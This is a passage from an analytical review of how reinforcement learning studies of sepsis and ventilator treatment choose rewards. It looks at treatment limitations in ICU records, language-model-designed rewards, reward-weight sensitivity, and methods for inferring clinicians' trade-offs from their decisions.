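The share of patients with an early limitation also varied widely between units, from 0 to 27.5% across the 162 eICU units with at least 100 admissions. Nyambod and colleagues found that the rate in the highest fifth of units was 3.6 times the rate in the lowest fifth, and still 2.9 times after they weighted patients to match on 12 characteristics, including age and severity. Hart and colleagues had found a similar spread in the share of patients who arrived with limitations, from under 1% to 20.9% after risk adjustment. *Limitation of life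 support techniques at admission to the intensive care unit*, a study of 39 units in 2011, also found that the hospital influenced the decision.

Some of this variation may come from patients' preferences or from illness that the data don't capture, and some may only reflect differences in paperwork. But units probably also differ in how readily they limit treatment. Similar patients may then have been treated with different goals depending on the hospital, and a policy learned from pooled records would attribute the resulting differences in outcomes to the doses.

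A recorded limitation also doesn't guarantee that staff followed it. Penn Today reports that in the study by Hart and colleagues, 23% of patients who arrived with limitations received cardiopulmonary resuscitation in intensive care. The figure was below 5% in some units and above 90% in others. Some of these patients had limited other treatments but never refused resuscitation, and others may have changed their minds.

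### The effect on the doctors' score

Patients with an early limitation account for a tenth of the eICU admissions but a third of the deaths (3,986 of 12,061). With rewards of ±100, the average return equals 100 minus 200 times the death rate, which gives 82.3 for all admissions and 87.0 for those under full therapy.

If an evaluation compared the doctors' average across all patients with a policy's score on mostly full-therapy patients, the policy would therefore have an advantage of up to 4.7 points even if it changed no doses. Weighting methods can produce a similar comparison because they give little weight to patients whose treatment departs from the policy.

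Part of the gap reflects age and illness rather than goals. Patients with limitations were older (median age 77 for those with limits on resuscitation, against 63 under full therapy) and sicker, and many would have died even with full therapy. The severity score, which allows a rough correction, predicted about 3,190 deaths among the patients with limitations. If they had died at 0.62 times the predicted rate, as the full-therapy patients did, about 1,980 would have died instead of 3,986, and the average return for all admissions would have been 85.2. By this estimate, measured differences in age and illness explain about 1.8 of the 4.7 points and leave 2.9 unexplained.

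Even the 2.9 points are not purely an effect of goals. The correction assumes that the score is wrong by the same factor at every level of risk. Doctors also limit treatment partly because they see signs of a poor prognosis that the score misses, as Nyambod and colleagues acknowledge. Removing only the 878 patients under comfort measures, for whom survival clearly was not the aim, raises the average from 82.3 to just 83.1. Most of the gap comes from patients whose doctors may well have hoped to save them while limiting treatment.

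Hospitals already face a version of this problem when benchmarking programmes rank intensive care units by their ratio of observed to expected deaths. When Nyambod and colleagues added treatment limitation to the model of expected deaths, 38 of the 162 units moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Among the units that limited treatment most often, the ratio improved from 1.01 to 0.88.

Nyambod and colleagues do not say whether benchmarking should adjust for treatment limitations. If limitations reflect what patients want, units should not be penalized for them. But if a unit gives poor care, and its doctors then limit treatment because the patient has deteriorated, adjusting would excuse the unit for a death that better care might have prevented. A researcher who excludes patients with limitations from the doctors' score takes the same risk. Counting only early orders reduces this risk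 because the unit has had less time to affect the patient. Adjusting only for orders from the first four hours still moved 16 units into a different quartile.

### Goals change during a stay

Doctors and families often revise a patient's goal. In the eICU data, 62.3% of comfort orders followed an earlier entry for full therapy, even though the study looked only at the first 24 hours. The median comfort order came 11 hours after admission.

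Later decisions are common too. Chavez and colleagues followed 10,157 Stanford patients who had no limitation when they started life support. Later, 1,669 of them received an order that limited treatment, including 770 (about 1 in 13 of all the patients followed) who moved to comfort care. In the German units, the median time from admission to the first limitation was two days. Giabicani and colleagues found a median of eight days among 4,671 patients with COVID-19 in France, Belgium and Switzerland, well beyond the 72 hours of data that the AI Clinician used.

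The goal can also change in the other direction. In the study by Hart and colleagues, 18% of patients who arrived with treatment limitations had them reversed during their stay in intensive care.

A limitation is often in place by the time a patient dies. One was in place for 42% of deaths within 90 days in the COVID-19 study, 66% of hospital deaths in Singapore, 82% of hospital deaths among the Stanford patients and 86% of deaths in the German units. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies cover different patients and define limitations differently. The limitations didn't necessarily cause the deaths, since doctors often limit treatment when they think a patient is about to die. In the German units, the median time from first limitation to death was about a day.

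A reward for survival penalises early doses even when the patient dies after a later change of goal. Vasopressors, whose doses a sepsis policy is supposed to improve, are especially prone to this problem. At Stanford, patients on vasoactive infusions, a group of drugs that includes vasopressors, moved to comfort care at 1.76 times the rate of other patients, after adjustment for measured severity. In the COVID-19 study, doctors who withdrew treatment stopped vasopressors in 53% of cases.

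### Workload, payment and legal risk

Doctors may also have aims unrelated to the patient's good. The evidence on these is much weaker, partly because few doctors would admit to them.

The COVID-19 study tested the influence of workload when beds were under heavy pressure. Giabicani and colleagues divided the number of COVID-19 patients in each region's intensive care units by the number of beds the region had before the pandemic. If doctors gave up on patients to free beds, treatment limitations should have become more common as this load rose. But compared with loads of up to 100%, the odds of a limitation were 30% lower at loads of 100 to 150% and 37% lower at 150 to 200%, with no clear difference above 200%. This is some evidence that doctors did not limit treatment to free beds, but the measure describes a region, not a particular doctor's workload. Crowded hospitals may also have turned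 away the frailest patients before they reached intensive care. Giabicani and colleagues cite earlier work that did suggest that pressure on beds influences these decisions.

In the Singapore study, patients with smaller government subsidies for their hospital bills had about a third lower odds of having treatment withdrawn (odds ratio 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.99). The interval barely excludes an odds ratio of 1, meaning no difference, and the study found no such association for withholding treatment. The more heavily subsidised patients may have been less healthy in ways the data did not capture, or their families may have worried more about the cost. Neither explanation involves the doctor's own income. Financial incentives could even encourage units to keep patients alive, since some systems base payments to units partly on their mortality ratios.

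The German doctors did not name legal or economic concerns among their main considerations for any patient. They mostly cited good medical practice (52%), the patient's best interest (27%) and the patient's own decision or advance directive (19%). Doctors would be unlikely to write "fear of a lawsuit" on a research form, so these answers are weak evidence of how often that fear plays a part.

### Which goals reach the records?

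Structured fields record outcomes and orders best. In the eICU data, 96% of admissions had a code status entry (full therapy or some limitation) within 24 hours. These entries are timestamped, so a researcher can often find out whether and when a doctor was free to use every treatment.

The reason for a limitation is harder to find. The Swiss registry is unusual in also recording whether the reason was the patient's wishes, a surrogate's decision or the doctors' judgement that further treatment would be futile. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 48% of limitations were based on the patient's advance directives. In Germany, doctors named the patient's request as the main reason in only 14.5% of cases. They most often cited a lack of response to maximal treatment (34.6%), which is a belief about what treatment can do. A doctor who would still like to save the patient but thinks it impossible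 may enter the same order as one who is following a refusal of treatment.

When treatment limitations are missing from the data, the estimated effects of recorded variables can also be distorted. In Switzerland, every extra ten years of age more than doubled the odds of a limitation at admission, and women had 26% higher odds than men after adjustment. An algorithm that has patients' age and sex but not their code status may attribute deaths that followed a limitation to age, sex, or the doses the patients received.

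Conversations about comfort, function and acceptable treatment are more likely to be recorded in notes than in structured data. Chavez and colleagues could not use living wills or records of family meetings because their structured data did not include them. Notes still have to be interpreted, and readers can disagree, as the two physicians mentioned earlier sometimes did.

Some goals are unlikely to appear in either place. A doctor has little reason to write down how many days of discomfort a small chance of survival is worth, or that a full ward influenced a decision. Even the patient's wishes may be missing because nobody at the hospital knew them, and in that case even a perfect reading of the notes could not recover them. Denke and colleagues report that doctors knew what the patient wanted in only 641 of 1,092 cases, mostly from families.

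## How do researchers choose the reward, and how much does the choice change?

A learning algorithm needs a reward for every patient, including those whose wishes nobody at the hospital knew, so the researcher has to supply one. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025), in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call this the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical care. They argue that healthcare lacks the natural score that games have, so researchers have to craft, validate and interpret a reward.

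Most researchers write the reward by hand, as a formula. In 2026, two overlapping teams at the National University of Singapore used language models for part of this work. One had a model write the formula, and the other had a model grade discharge summaries.

### Rewards written by hand

The simplest formula ignores everything until the patient's course ends at step T:

r_t = 0 before T, and then +R if the patient survives or −R if the patient dies.

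The AI Clinician uses a reward of this kind, giving +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if not. A researcher who uses such a reward assumes that doctors were aiming at survival, and also has to decide how long to count deaths. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, use a survival reward as a baseline but count only deaths in intensive care. They argue that an algorithm should be judged only on what it controls, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge may train it to treat stabilising and discharging a patient as a mistake. This is a fair point about learning, but doctors may well care whether a patient is alive in three months. The rule also counts a patient discharged to a hospice as a success.

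A single number at the end says little about which of many doses mattered, so researchers often add a signal at every step. In sepsis they commonly use the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24 (higher is worse), and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, give this version:

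r_t = c₀ · tanh(number of failing organ systems) + c₁ · (SOFA_t+1 − SOFA_t) + c₂ · tanh(lactate_t+1 − lactate_t)

The researchers add a reward for survival at the end. The formula penalises organ failure and rising lactate only if its three coefficients are negative. The overall reward suits a doctor who wants to reverse organ failure quickly, which is a reasonable aim when everyone is trying to save the patient.

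The details contain medical judgments that probably nobody intended. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. One failing organ system gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so in this term the first failure lowers the reward far more than the third. The term for changes in SOFA partly offsets this. The SOFA score also adds points for vasopressor treatment, and more points for higher doses. Starting the drug can therefore worsen the score before the patient has had time to respond.

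Tan and colleagues also test a reward based on NEWS2, an early warning score that hospital staff use to spot patients who are deteriorating. It adds up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen levels, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen, up to a maximum of 20. Before the last step, the reward is

r_t = −NEWS2_t+1 / 20,

and the last step brings −1 for a death in hospital or 0 for survival. The implied goal is normal vital signs, as soon as possible. But every step with an abnormal score costs something, so a quick death can cost less than a slow recovery. Take an invented patient who spends 17 steps with a score of 6 and then survives. Ignoring discounting, her return is −5.1. Another patient, who spends two steps with a score of 14 and then dies, has a return of −2.4. No doctor would prefer the death. This may be one reason why, in the data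 of Tan and colleagues, the total NEWS2 reward has a weaker correlation with mortality (−0.48) than the SOFA-lactate reward (−0.63).

A blood pressure target is the easiest rule to write, such as +1 whenever mean arterial pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg. Xu and colleagues use this example to illustrate reward hacking, in which an algorithm collects the reward without achieving the goal the reward was meant to represent. Gottesman and colleagues describe such a case when they warn about excessive vasopressor doses.

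### Combining goals

Many researchers add a step-by-step signal to a survival reward. They then have to decide how much weight to give each, as with survival and side effects in the earlier drug example. Xu and colleagues complain that researchers choose these weights ad hoc and often make the final reward so large that the rest has little effect.

Researchers can add a signal to the reward without changing the goal by giving each state a potential Φ, a number that is higher for healthier states, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) at each step. Over a whole course of treatment, the intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum, leaving γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the final potential is set to zero, this total doesn't depend on what the doctor does, so the best policy stays the same. The potential only helps the algorithm find that policy sooner. The SOFA-lactate and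 NEWS2 rewards don't have this form, so they change the goal.

Researchers can also penalise actions directly:

r_t = outcome reward − p, if the dose is on a list of unsafe doses for the patient's state.

In 2022 Festor and colleagues, a team that included developers of the AI Clinician, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards in sepsis treatment. By their count, the AI Clinician's original policy made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of the four scenarios. They then changed the reward to discourage unsafe decisions, and reported that the retrained policy was safer without a loss in estimated performance.

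With such a penalty, the experts who write the list set part of the goal. The penalty is a sensible safeguard for a patient under full treatment. But if the list includes withholding vasopressors at very low blood pressure, the doctor of the 70-year-old woman who declined them would incur a penalty for respecting her refusal.

Researchers can instead leave the reward unchanged and restrict the actions. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this for ventilator settings in patients with COVID-19. While a patient was on the ventilator, the restricted policy could move each setting up or down by only one band at a time.

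### Keeping only admissible rewards

Researchers might rule out some of the many available reward formulas. *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020) proposes two conditions for an admissible reward. A policy learned from it must not perform too differently from past practice, and the past data must allow a high-confidence estimate of the policy's performance. The conditions are meant to keep researchers from proposing unreasonable policies where mistakes are dangerous.

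The earlier example of the drug with side effects shows how such a filter could work. Suppose doctors nearly always withheld the drug, and a researcher wants to know which weights w on survival the filter would allow.

1. For each w, the researcher finds the best policy. It gives the drug if w is above 0.8 and otherwise withholds it.
2. The researcher compares the policy's score with the doctors'. Up to w = 0.8 the scores are the same, because both withhold the drug. Above 0.8 the policy leads by 0.25w − 0.20, which comes to 0.05 at w = 1. If the researcher tolerates a difference of 0.03, weights above 0.92 drop out.
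3. The researcher checks the evidence. For weights between 0.8 and 0.92 the policy gives everyone the drug, but the records contain few patients who received it. The estimate is too uncertain, so these weights drop out too.

The filter keeps every weight from 0 to 0.8. Survival has no weight at w = 0, so the filter has removed risky policies but kept some very odd goals. It has also removed the goal that the AI Clinician's developers chose, which was survival alone.

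One of the four doctors in that example had a weight of 0.9 and withheld the drug because she underestimated its effect. Her true goal is inadmissible here, so the researcher would never discover her mistake. A method that stays this close to past practice can't show that doctors were widely wrong. That limitation may be acceptable if the aim is a policy that is safe to try, but it makes admissibility a poor guide to what doctors wanted.

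### A reward written by a language model

Xu and colleagues use a language model to design much of the reward. Their system, medR, gives the model a statistical summary of each variable in the records, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death. The model then picks the most important variables. The researchers repeat the request several times, keep the variables picked most often, and ask clinicians to check them. For sepsis, the list was the SOFA score, lactate, base excess (a measure of the blood's acidity), urine output, blood pressure and heart rate.

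The model then writes computer code for a potential:

Φ = time decay × sum over the variables of (weight × health score × freshness)

The health score is highest when a variable is in its healthy range. Freshness falls with the time since the last measurement, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence that the patient is stable now. The time decay shrinks the potential as the stay goes on, to discourage needlessly long stays. The reward is the change in potential minus a cost for the doses:

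r_t = γΦ_t+1 − Φ_t − λ · (dose cost)

In a sample sepsis reward from Xu and colleagues, the health score for mean arterial pressure peaks at 75 mmHg and falls to 0.61 at 57 or 93 mmHg. The goal therefore includes a blood pressure target again, although a language model set it and blood pressure is one of six variables.

The model writes 20 candidate rewards. Xu and colleagues test each against the recorded courses with three correlations. A good reward should give higher totals to patients who survived with stable organ function, lower totals where the measurements were old, and higher totals where patients improved on small doses. From the candidates that no other candidate beats all round, the researchers take the one with the best overall balance. Survival thus helps to select the reward but isn't part of it. (As printed, the formula for stable organ function also counts a large improvement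 in SOFA against the patient.)

Without a separate survival reward, the potential becomes the goal. The intermediate terms still cancel, so the return depends on the patient's condition at the start, her condition at the end, and the total penalty for the doses. The policy can't change her starting condition, so it trades off her final condition, which is worth at most 1, against the penalty for the drugs she receives.

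In the printed sample, the reward falls by 0.125 for each hour on the middle vasopressor dose. Over nine hours, the penalty exceeds the difference in reward between the worst possible final state and a perfect one. No recovery could therefore offset the penalty for nine hours or more at that dose, though some patients with septic shock need vasopressors for days. The learning algorithm limits this problem because it keeps to doses that doctors often gave in similar states. Even so, the medR policies tended to give lower doses than policies trained on hand-written rewards.

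Xu and colleagues tested medR on fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and a form of dialysis for 857. They compared it with hand-written rewards for survival, step-by-step physiology, or both. They also tried two simpler uses of language models, in which a model either distributed rewards along each patient's course or wrote a reward function without the medR structure.

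Xu and colleagues scored all the policies on one scale, using weighted importance sampling with a common reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. In sepsis, the doctors scored −54.5, the policy trained on survival −45.3, the policy trained on SOFA alone −13.1, and the best medR policy −12.4. Xu and colleagues describe the medR result as 77.3% above the clinicians.

The gain from medR over the plain SOFA reward is small, and the 95% intervals overlap (−13.1 to −11.6 for medR, −14.0 to −12.2 for SOFA). For dialysis, the intervals of all the learned policies overlap. Ventilation is the only case in which medR clearly beats the hand-written rewards.

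The large gap between medR and the doctors is also hard to interpret, because the doctors were scored on a goal that DeepSeek-R1 wrote years after they had treated their patients. The policy trained for survival scored nearly as badly as the doctors, which suggests that the shared reward measures something quite different from survival. medR has no step for inferring what the doctors in the records were trying to achieve. Its reward combines what a language model has learned about healthy physiology with the researchers' instruction to prefer low doses.

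### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues start with discharge summaries, which doctors write about a patient's stay when the patient leaves hospital or dies. They argue that these summaries contain judgments about recovery and response to treatment that a table of laboratory values lacks. Their method, CN-PR, tries to turn these judgments into a reward.

They used 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5:

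- 1: a sudden or early death that treatment might have prevented
- 2: a death after a long or inevitable decline
- 3: survival with a poor outcome, such as new and lasting dependence on dialysis
- 4: partial recovery
- 5: good recovery

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative the summary was about sepsis treatment.

Tan and colleagues then formed pairs of patients with different scores and trained a reward that would give the better course the higher return. If R_i and R_j are the returns of two patients, the probability that i had the better course is

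P(i better than j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Returns of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the reward for each state and dose so that the patient with the higher score also has the higher return. A pair gets more weight if the scores are far apart and both summaries are informative. For scores of 5 and 3 with informativeness ratings of 0.9 and 0.5, the weight is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The result is a reward for every four-hour step, although the model scored only whole stays.

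Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. Their agreement with the model was about as high as their agreement with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect), so the model evidently applies the scale much as doctors do. But the clinicians were using a scale that Tan and colleagues wrote, so their agreement doesn't show that the doctors who treated these patients had the same priorities.

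In the language model's instructions for patients near the end of life, hospice care, comfort measures only, or an order not to resuscitate combined with a plan not to escalate "strongly favors Score 3", a poor outcome. A summary might report that a patient wanted to stop aggressive treatment and that her doctors arranged a hospice place for her. The record would then contain her goal, which is unusual, and show that her care met it, but the model would still grade the outcome as poor.

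Another difficulty is that the doctor who writes the summary knows how the stay ended, which the doctor choosing a dose did not know. A summary is therefore better evidence of how doctors judge a stay in hindsight than of what they were aiming for during it. Still, CN-PR distinguishes a survivor who goes home well from one who will need dialysis for life. Many doctors surely care about that difference, which a reward for survival alone ignores.

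Tan and colleagues trained policies on four rewards with the same algorithm and settings, and added a policy that picks doses at random. They measured how far each patient's actual doses were from a policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse as the distance grew, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity. They did not compare the policies' values, which they consider ill-posed because each policy has its own reward. The table gives the change in outcomes for each standard deviation of extra distance, with odds ratios calculated from their coefficients.

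| Policy trained on | Odds of death in hospital | Days alive without organ support (first 7 days) | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries (CN-PR) | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| SOFA and lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| Survival | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| Nothing (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

On this measure, CN-PR does as well as the survival reward on mortality and better on recovery. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They describe all these results as associations, not effects of treatment.

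The last row gives a reason for that caution. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but patients whose doctors strayed further from random doses came out of shock about four hours sooner (95% interval 3.5 to 4.8). Random doses contain no medical knowledge, so this association presumably comes from differences between patients. On a scale of five dose bands, a dose of zero is on average 2 bands away from a random dose, while a middle dose is only 1.2 bands away. Patients who need no drugs are thus the furthest from the random policy, and they also tend to recover fastest, a difference that the adjustment for severity has not removed.

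The same bias can favour a policy that recommends little treatment, as the CN-PR policy does for milder cases. A patient's distance from such a policy largely measures how much treatment the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. Another finding, that patients far from the CN-PR policy had received more fluid and vasopressor, is therefore nearly automatic.

### How much does the choice matter?

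In a 2020 sensitivity analysis of a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for sepsis, Lu, Shahn and colleagues varied the reward and other settings, such as the input variables, the length of the time steps and the random seed used in training. They found that these settings could change the learned policy significantly. Roggeveen and colleagues cite this work in warning that even small changes in the reward can have profound effects. Because the random seed can also change the policy, two policies trained on different rewards may differ partly by chance.

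Roggeveen and colleagues ran the largest test of reward weights, on 1,118 Dutch patients with COVID-19. Their policies set two controls on the ventilator, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath. The reward combined short-term changes in gas exchange with a final reward based on survival, length of stay and discharge destination. The researchers didn't know how to balance these two parts, so they trained models with six relative weights, from 0.25 to 8.

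Roggeveen and colleagues derived 138,240 policies from 69,120 models and applied the restriction on large changes described above to half of the policies. Of all these policies, 17,182 did well under the weight used in their training. When the researchers scored those 17,182 under the other five weights, 44% no longer did well, even though the reward's components stayed the same. A researcher who tests a policy only on its own reward can therefore easily mistake a result about one trade-off for a result about good care. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures may come from overfitting rather than from a real conflict between the goals.

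The policies that passed are more reassuring, because people who disagree about the weights could still agree on the policy. But the test covers only goals the researchers thought to include. They used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because they had too little data from after discharge. If it is a poor stand-in, none of the six weights can correct for that. The researchers suggest that patients' own preferences, such as survival or quality of life, could guide the choice of reward. For past patients, this would work only if someone had recorded those preferences.

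Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, estimate mortality under different rewards. They built their reward with a form of inverse reinforcement learning, combining factors that contribute to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. The policies compared below were trained on different versions of this reward. Three used a single version (3.0, 3.0⁺ or 4.0), three used a combination of two, and one used all three.

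| Reward used in training | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.028 | 14.5% ± 0.6% |
| 3.0⁺ | −0.180 | 17.2% ± 0.5% |
| 4.0 | −0.025 | 14.7% ± 0.6% |
| 3.0 and 3.0⁺ | 0.029 | 14.1% ± 0.6% |
| 3.0 and 4.0 | 0.037 | 13.9% ± 0.5% |
| 3.0⁺ and 4.0 | 0.231 | 11.3% ± 0.4% |
| All three | 0.155 | 12.2% ± 0.4% |
| Clinicians (observed practice) | −0.029 | 14.5% ± 0.5% |

Depending on the reward, the learned policy appears to lead to about three fewer deaths per hundred patients than the doctors' decisions, no difference, or almost three more deaths. The doctors' decisions are the same in every comparison. The effect of combining versions of the reward is also hard to predict from their separate results. Version 3.0⁺ gives the worst result on its own but the best in combination with 4.0, and adding 3.0 to that pair makes the result worse.

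These percentages are estimates, since no patient was treated under any of the seven policies. In the results Yu and Huang report, mortality falls almost linearly as the estimated value rises, by about 1.4 percentage points for every 0.1. They may therefore have calculated the mortality from the value, in which case any error in the value also affects the mortality. The spread from 11.3% to 17.2% is good evidence that the estimate is sensitive to the reward, but much weaker evidence that the best-scoring policy would save lives, partly because the best of seven uncertain estimates is likely to be too optimistic.

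If Yu and Huang had reported only their best policy, readers would have seen a learned policy that beat the doctors by 3.2 points and would not have known about the six others. Basu and colleagues want researchers to publish reward design as a contribution in its own right, which would make this kind of selective reporting easier to spot. They also want the field to benchmark rewards against each other, which is harder because someone would first have to decide which goal counts as correct.

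## Can the trade-offs clinicians made be estimated from single decisions?

A researcher can try to estimate the weights in a composite outcome from what doctors did, instead of choosing them. Suppose the records contain survival and side effects, but not how much each mattered to the doctor. The simplest evidence is a single decision, such as whether to give one drug to one patient.

### Two patients, one weight

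Suppose a doctor knows the effects of the invented drug described earlier (5 more points of survival, 20 more of severe side effects) and withholds it without making a mistake. That doctor's weight w on survival must be below 0.8. We learn very little from this, since a doctor who cared nothing for survival would also withhold the drug.

Now suppose the same doctor sees a second patient, for whom the drug raises survival by 10 points and severe side effects by 15. Treatment is right if

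0.10w > 0.15(1 − w), that is, if w > 0.6.

If the doctor treats this patient, w must be above 0.6. Together, the two decisions imply that w is between 0.6 and 0.8, so the doctor thinks a death is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a severe side effect. Decisions about more patients with thresholds inside that range would narrow it.

The range from 0.6 to 0.8 holds only if the doctor applied the same weight to both patients. Perhaps the first patient dreaded side effects and the second would have accepted almost anything to live, so the doctor used weights of 0.3 and 0.95. The doctor would have made the same two decisions, but both weights would lie outside the range.

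The bracket also makes no allowance for mistakes. A doctor who treated the first patient but not the second would need a weight both above 0.8 and below 0.6. Among hundreds of real decisions, a few mistakes are enough to rule out every possible weight.

### Allowing for mistakes

Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, get around this by assuming that doctors try to choose the best treatment for each patient and don't always succeed. Their method covers one decision between two treatments, judged on two outcomes, Y and Z, for which higher is better. A patient's utility is

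u = w(X)·Y + (1 − w(X))·Z,

where X stands for the patient's recorded characteristics and w(X) is a weight between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, every patient has the same weight. The method then works as follows.

1. The researcher fits two models to the records, which predict Y and Z for each patient under each treatment.
2. For a candidate weight, the researcher combines the two predictions and notes which treatment would be best for each patient.
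3. The researcher compares these treatments with the ones doctors chose, and estimates the probability that a doctor picks the best one. This probability can depend on the patient, through the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−Xβ)), where β is a set of coefficients.
4. The researcher calculates how likely the doctors' decisions are under that weight and those probabilities, repeats this for other weights, and keeps the combination that makes the decisions most likely.

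Statisticians call the quantity in the last step a pseudo-likelihood, because it uses estimates of the best treatments in place of the true ones. If the weight also varies between patients, there are too many combinations to try each one, so an algorithm explores them by a random walk.

Suppose 100 patients are like the first patient above and 100 are like the second, and doctors treat 20 of the first group and 80 of the second.

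| Weight on survival | Best treatment | Decisions that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Drug for neither group | 100 of 200 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Drug for the second group only | 160 of 200 |
| Above 0.8 | Drug for both groups | 100 of 200 |

If doctors pick the best treatment with the same probability ρ for every patient, and k of n decisions match the best treatment under a given weight, the likelihood is ρᵏ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is highest when ρ equals k/n. A match rate of 80% makes the decisions far more likely than a rate of 50%, so the method returns a weight between 0.6 and 0.8 and estimates that doctors chose the best treatment 80% of the time. It can't narrow the range, because the same treatments are best for these patients under every weight in it.

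### What can go wrong with the fit

The fit therefore requires patients who differ in how much they stand to gain and lose from treatment. If the drug had the same two effects in everyone, the method could only show whether w lies above or below a single threshold.

The method also needs accurate outcome models, so missing information is a problem here too. Luckett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule it out from observational data. If doctors withheld the drug because of unrecorded kidney problems, their caution would appear in the estimates as a greater dislike of side effects, or as mistakes. Shared false beliefs cause a similar error. A doctor with a weight of 0.9 who thinks the drug saves half as many lives as it does will treat the same patients as a well-informed doctor with a weight of 0.82.

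Luckett and colleagues prove that the weight and the probability are identifiable under certain technical conditions. They also give a simpler sufficient condition, that doctors always do better than a coin toss. This condition matters because the likelihood formula treats matches and mismatches symmetrically. Suppose the doctors in the table had treated 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Weights between 0.6 and 0.8 would then match only 40 of the 200 decisions, but the likelihood would be just as high as before. The method would again return a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, but would estimate that doctors choose the worse treatment 80% of the time. That weight would be hard to interpret as the doctors' goal.

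### Simulated doctors

Luckett and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true weight. On average, treatment improved one outcome and worsened the other, by amounts that varied between patients. The table gives some results for a true weight of 0.25, with each row averaged over 500 simulated data sets.

| Patients | How often doctors choose the best treatment | Average estimated weight | Standard deviation | Wrong recommendations |
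|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 500 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 4% |
| 500 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1% |

The doctors' reliability matters more here than the number of patients. The estimate was more precise with 100 patients whose doctors were right 80% of the time than with 500 patients whose doctors were right 60% of the time.

The learned policies were also much better than the simulated doctors. In the hardest setting (the first row), the best possible policy had a value of 1.90, the learned policy 1.70 and the doctors 0.37. A policy that maximised only the more important outcome had a value of 1.76, so Luckett and colleagues' claim that their method improves on single-outcome policies isn't quite true in this setting. But a researcher wouldn't know in advance which outcome was more important, and maximising the other one gave just 0.38.

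The method needed more data when the weight varied between patients. With 100 patients, its policy performed about as well as the better single-outcome policy (a value of 1.65 against 1.66). With 500, it performed slightly better (1.71 against 1.66, with a best possible value of 1.74).

These good results come from simulated doctors who behaved as the method assumes. They had no private information and no goal besides the two outcomes, and the researchers used the correct type of outcome model. The simulations show that the method can recover a weight when its assumptions hold, but not whether real doctors satisfy them.

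### Antidepressants in bipolar disorder

Luckett and colleagues applied their method to data from STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder, in which patients alternate between depression and mania. Antidepressants may relieve the depression but can also set off mania, so doctors have to weigh that benefit against the risk. The study included a randomised trial, but the researchers estimated the weights from a separate group whose doctors had chosen the treatment, because randomly assigned treatments don't reflect a doctor's goals. They did use the trial to help decide which patient characteristics to include in the outcome models.

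The researchers fitted three versions of the method. Lower scores for depression and mania are better. The last column gives the improvement over the doctors' decisions, measured using the weights each version estimated.

| Version | Weight on depression | How often doctors chose the best treatment | Depression score | Mania score | Improvement in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and probability the same for all | 0.039 | 43.1% | 2.336 | 0.857 | 1.8% |
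| Only the probability varies | 0.039 | 44.0% | 2.324 | 0.838 | 3.9% |
| Both vary (averages) | 0.334 | 44.8% | 2.321 | 0.804 | 8.3% |
| Observed practice | – | – | 2.480 | 0.868 | 0% |

Read literally, a weight of 0.039 means that doctors cared about 25 times as much about a point on the mania scale as about a point on the depression scale. But by the method's own estimate, this weight matched only 43.1% of their decisions, which is worse than a coin toss. The method could still pick it because, in the first version, the likelihood depends only on how far the match rate is from 50%, in either direction. Of the weights it tried, 0.039 therefore had the lowest match rate, and none can have matched more than 56.9% of the decisions.

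Luckett and colleagues assume that doctors approximately maximise each patient's utility, but this result gives little support to that assumption. The doctors may have had goals besides the two scores, or unrecorded differences between patients may have made antidepressants look less useful than they are. In either case, the figure of 0.039 is poor evidence about what the doctors wanted.

The gains in the last column are uncertain too. The first two versions have the same estimated weight and the same outcome models, so they should recommend the same treatments. The difference between 1.8% and 3.9% presumably arose because the researchers re-estimated the weight on several subsets of the patients when they tested the policies. The 8.3% figure uses different weights, so it isn't comparable with the other two. The lower depression and mania scores don't depend on the weights and are better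 evidence that the policies could help, although the same unrecorded differences could distort them.

Luckett and colleagues also tested whether the weight varied between patients, and found strong evidence that it did (p < 0.001). But they couldn't tell which patients had which weights, because none of the coefficients they report for age, substance abuse, mood, insurance and race was more than 1.4 times its standard error.

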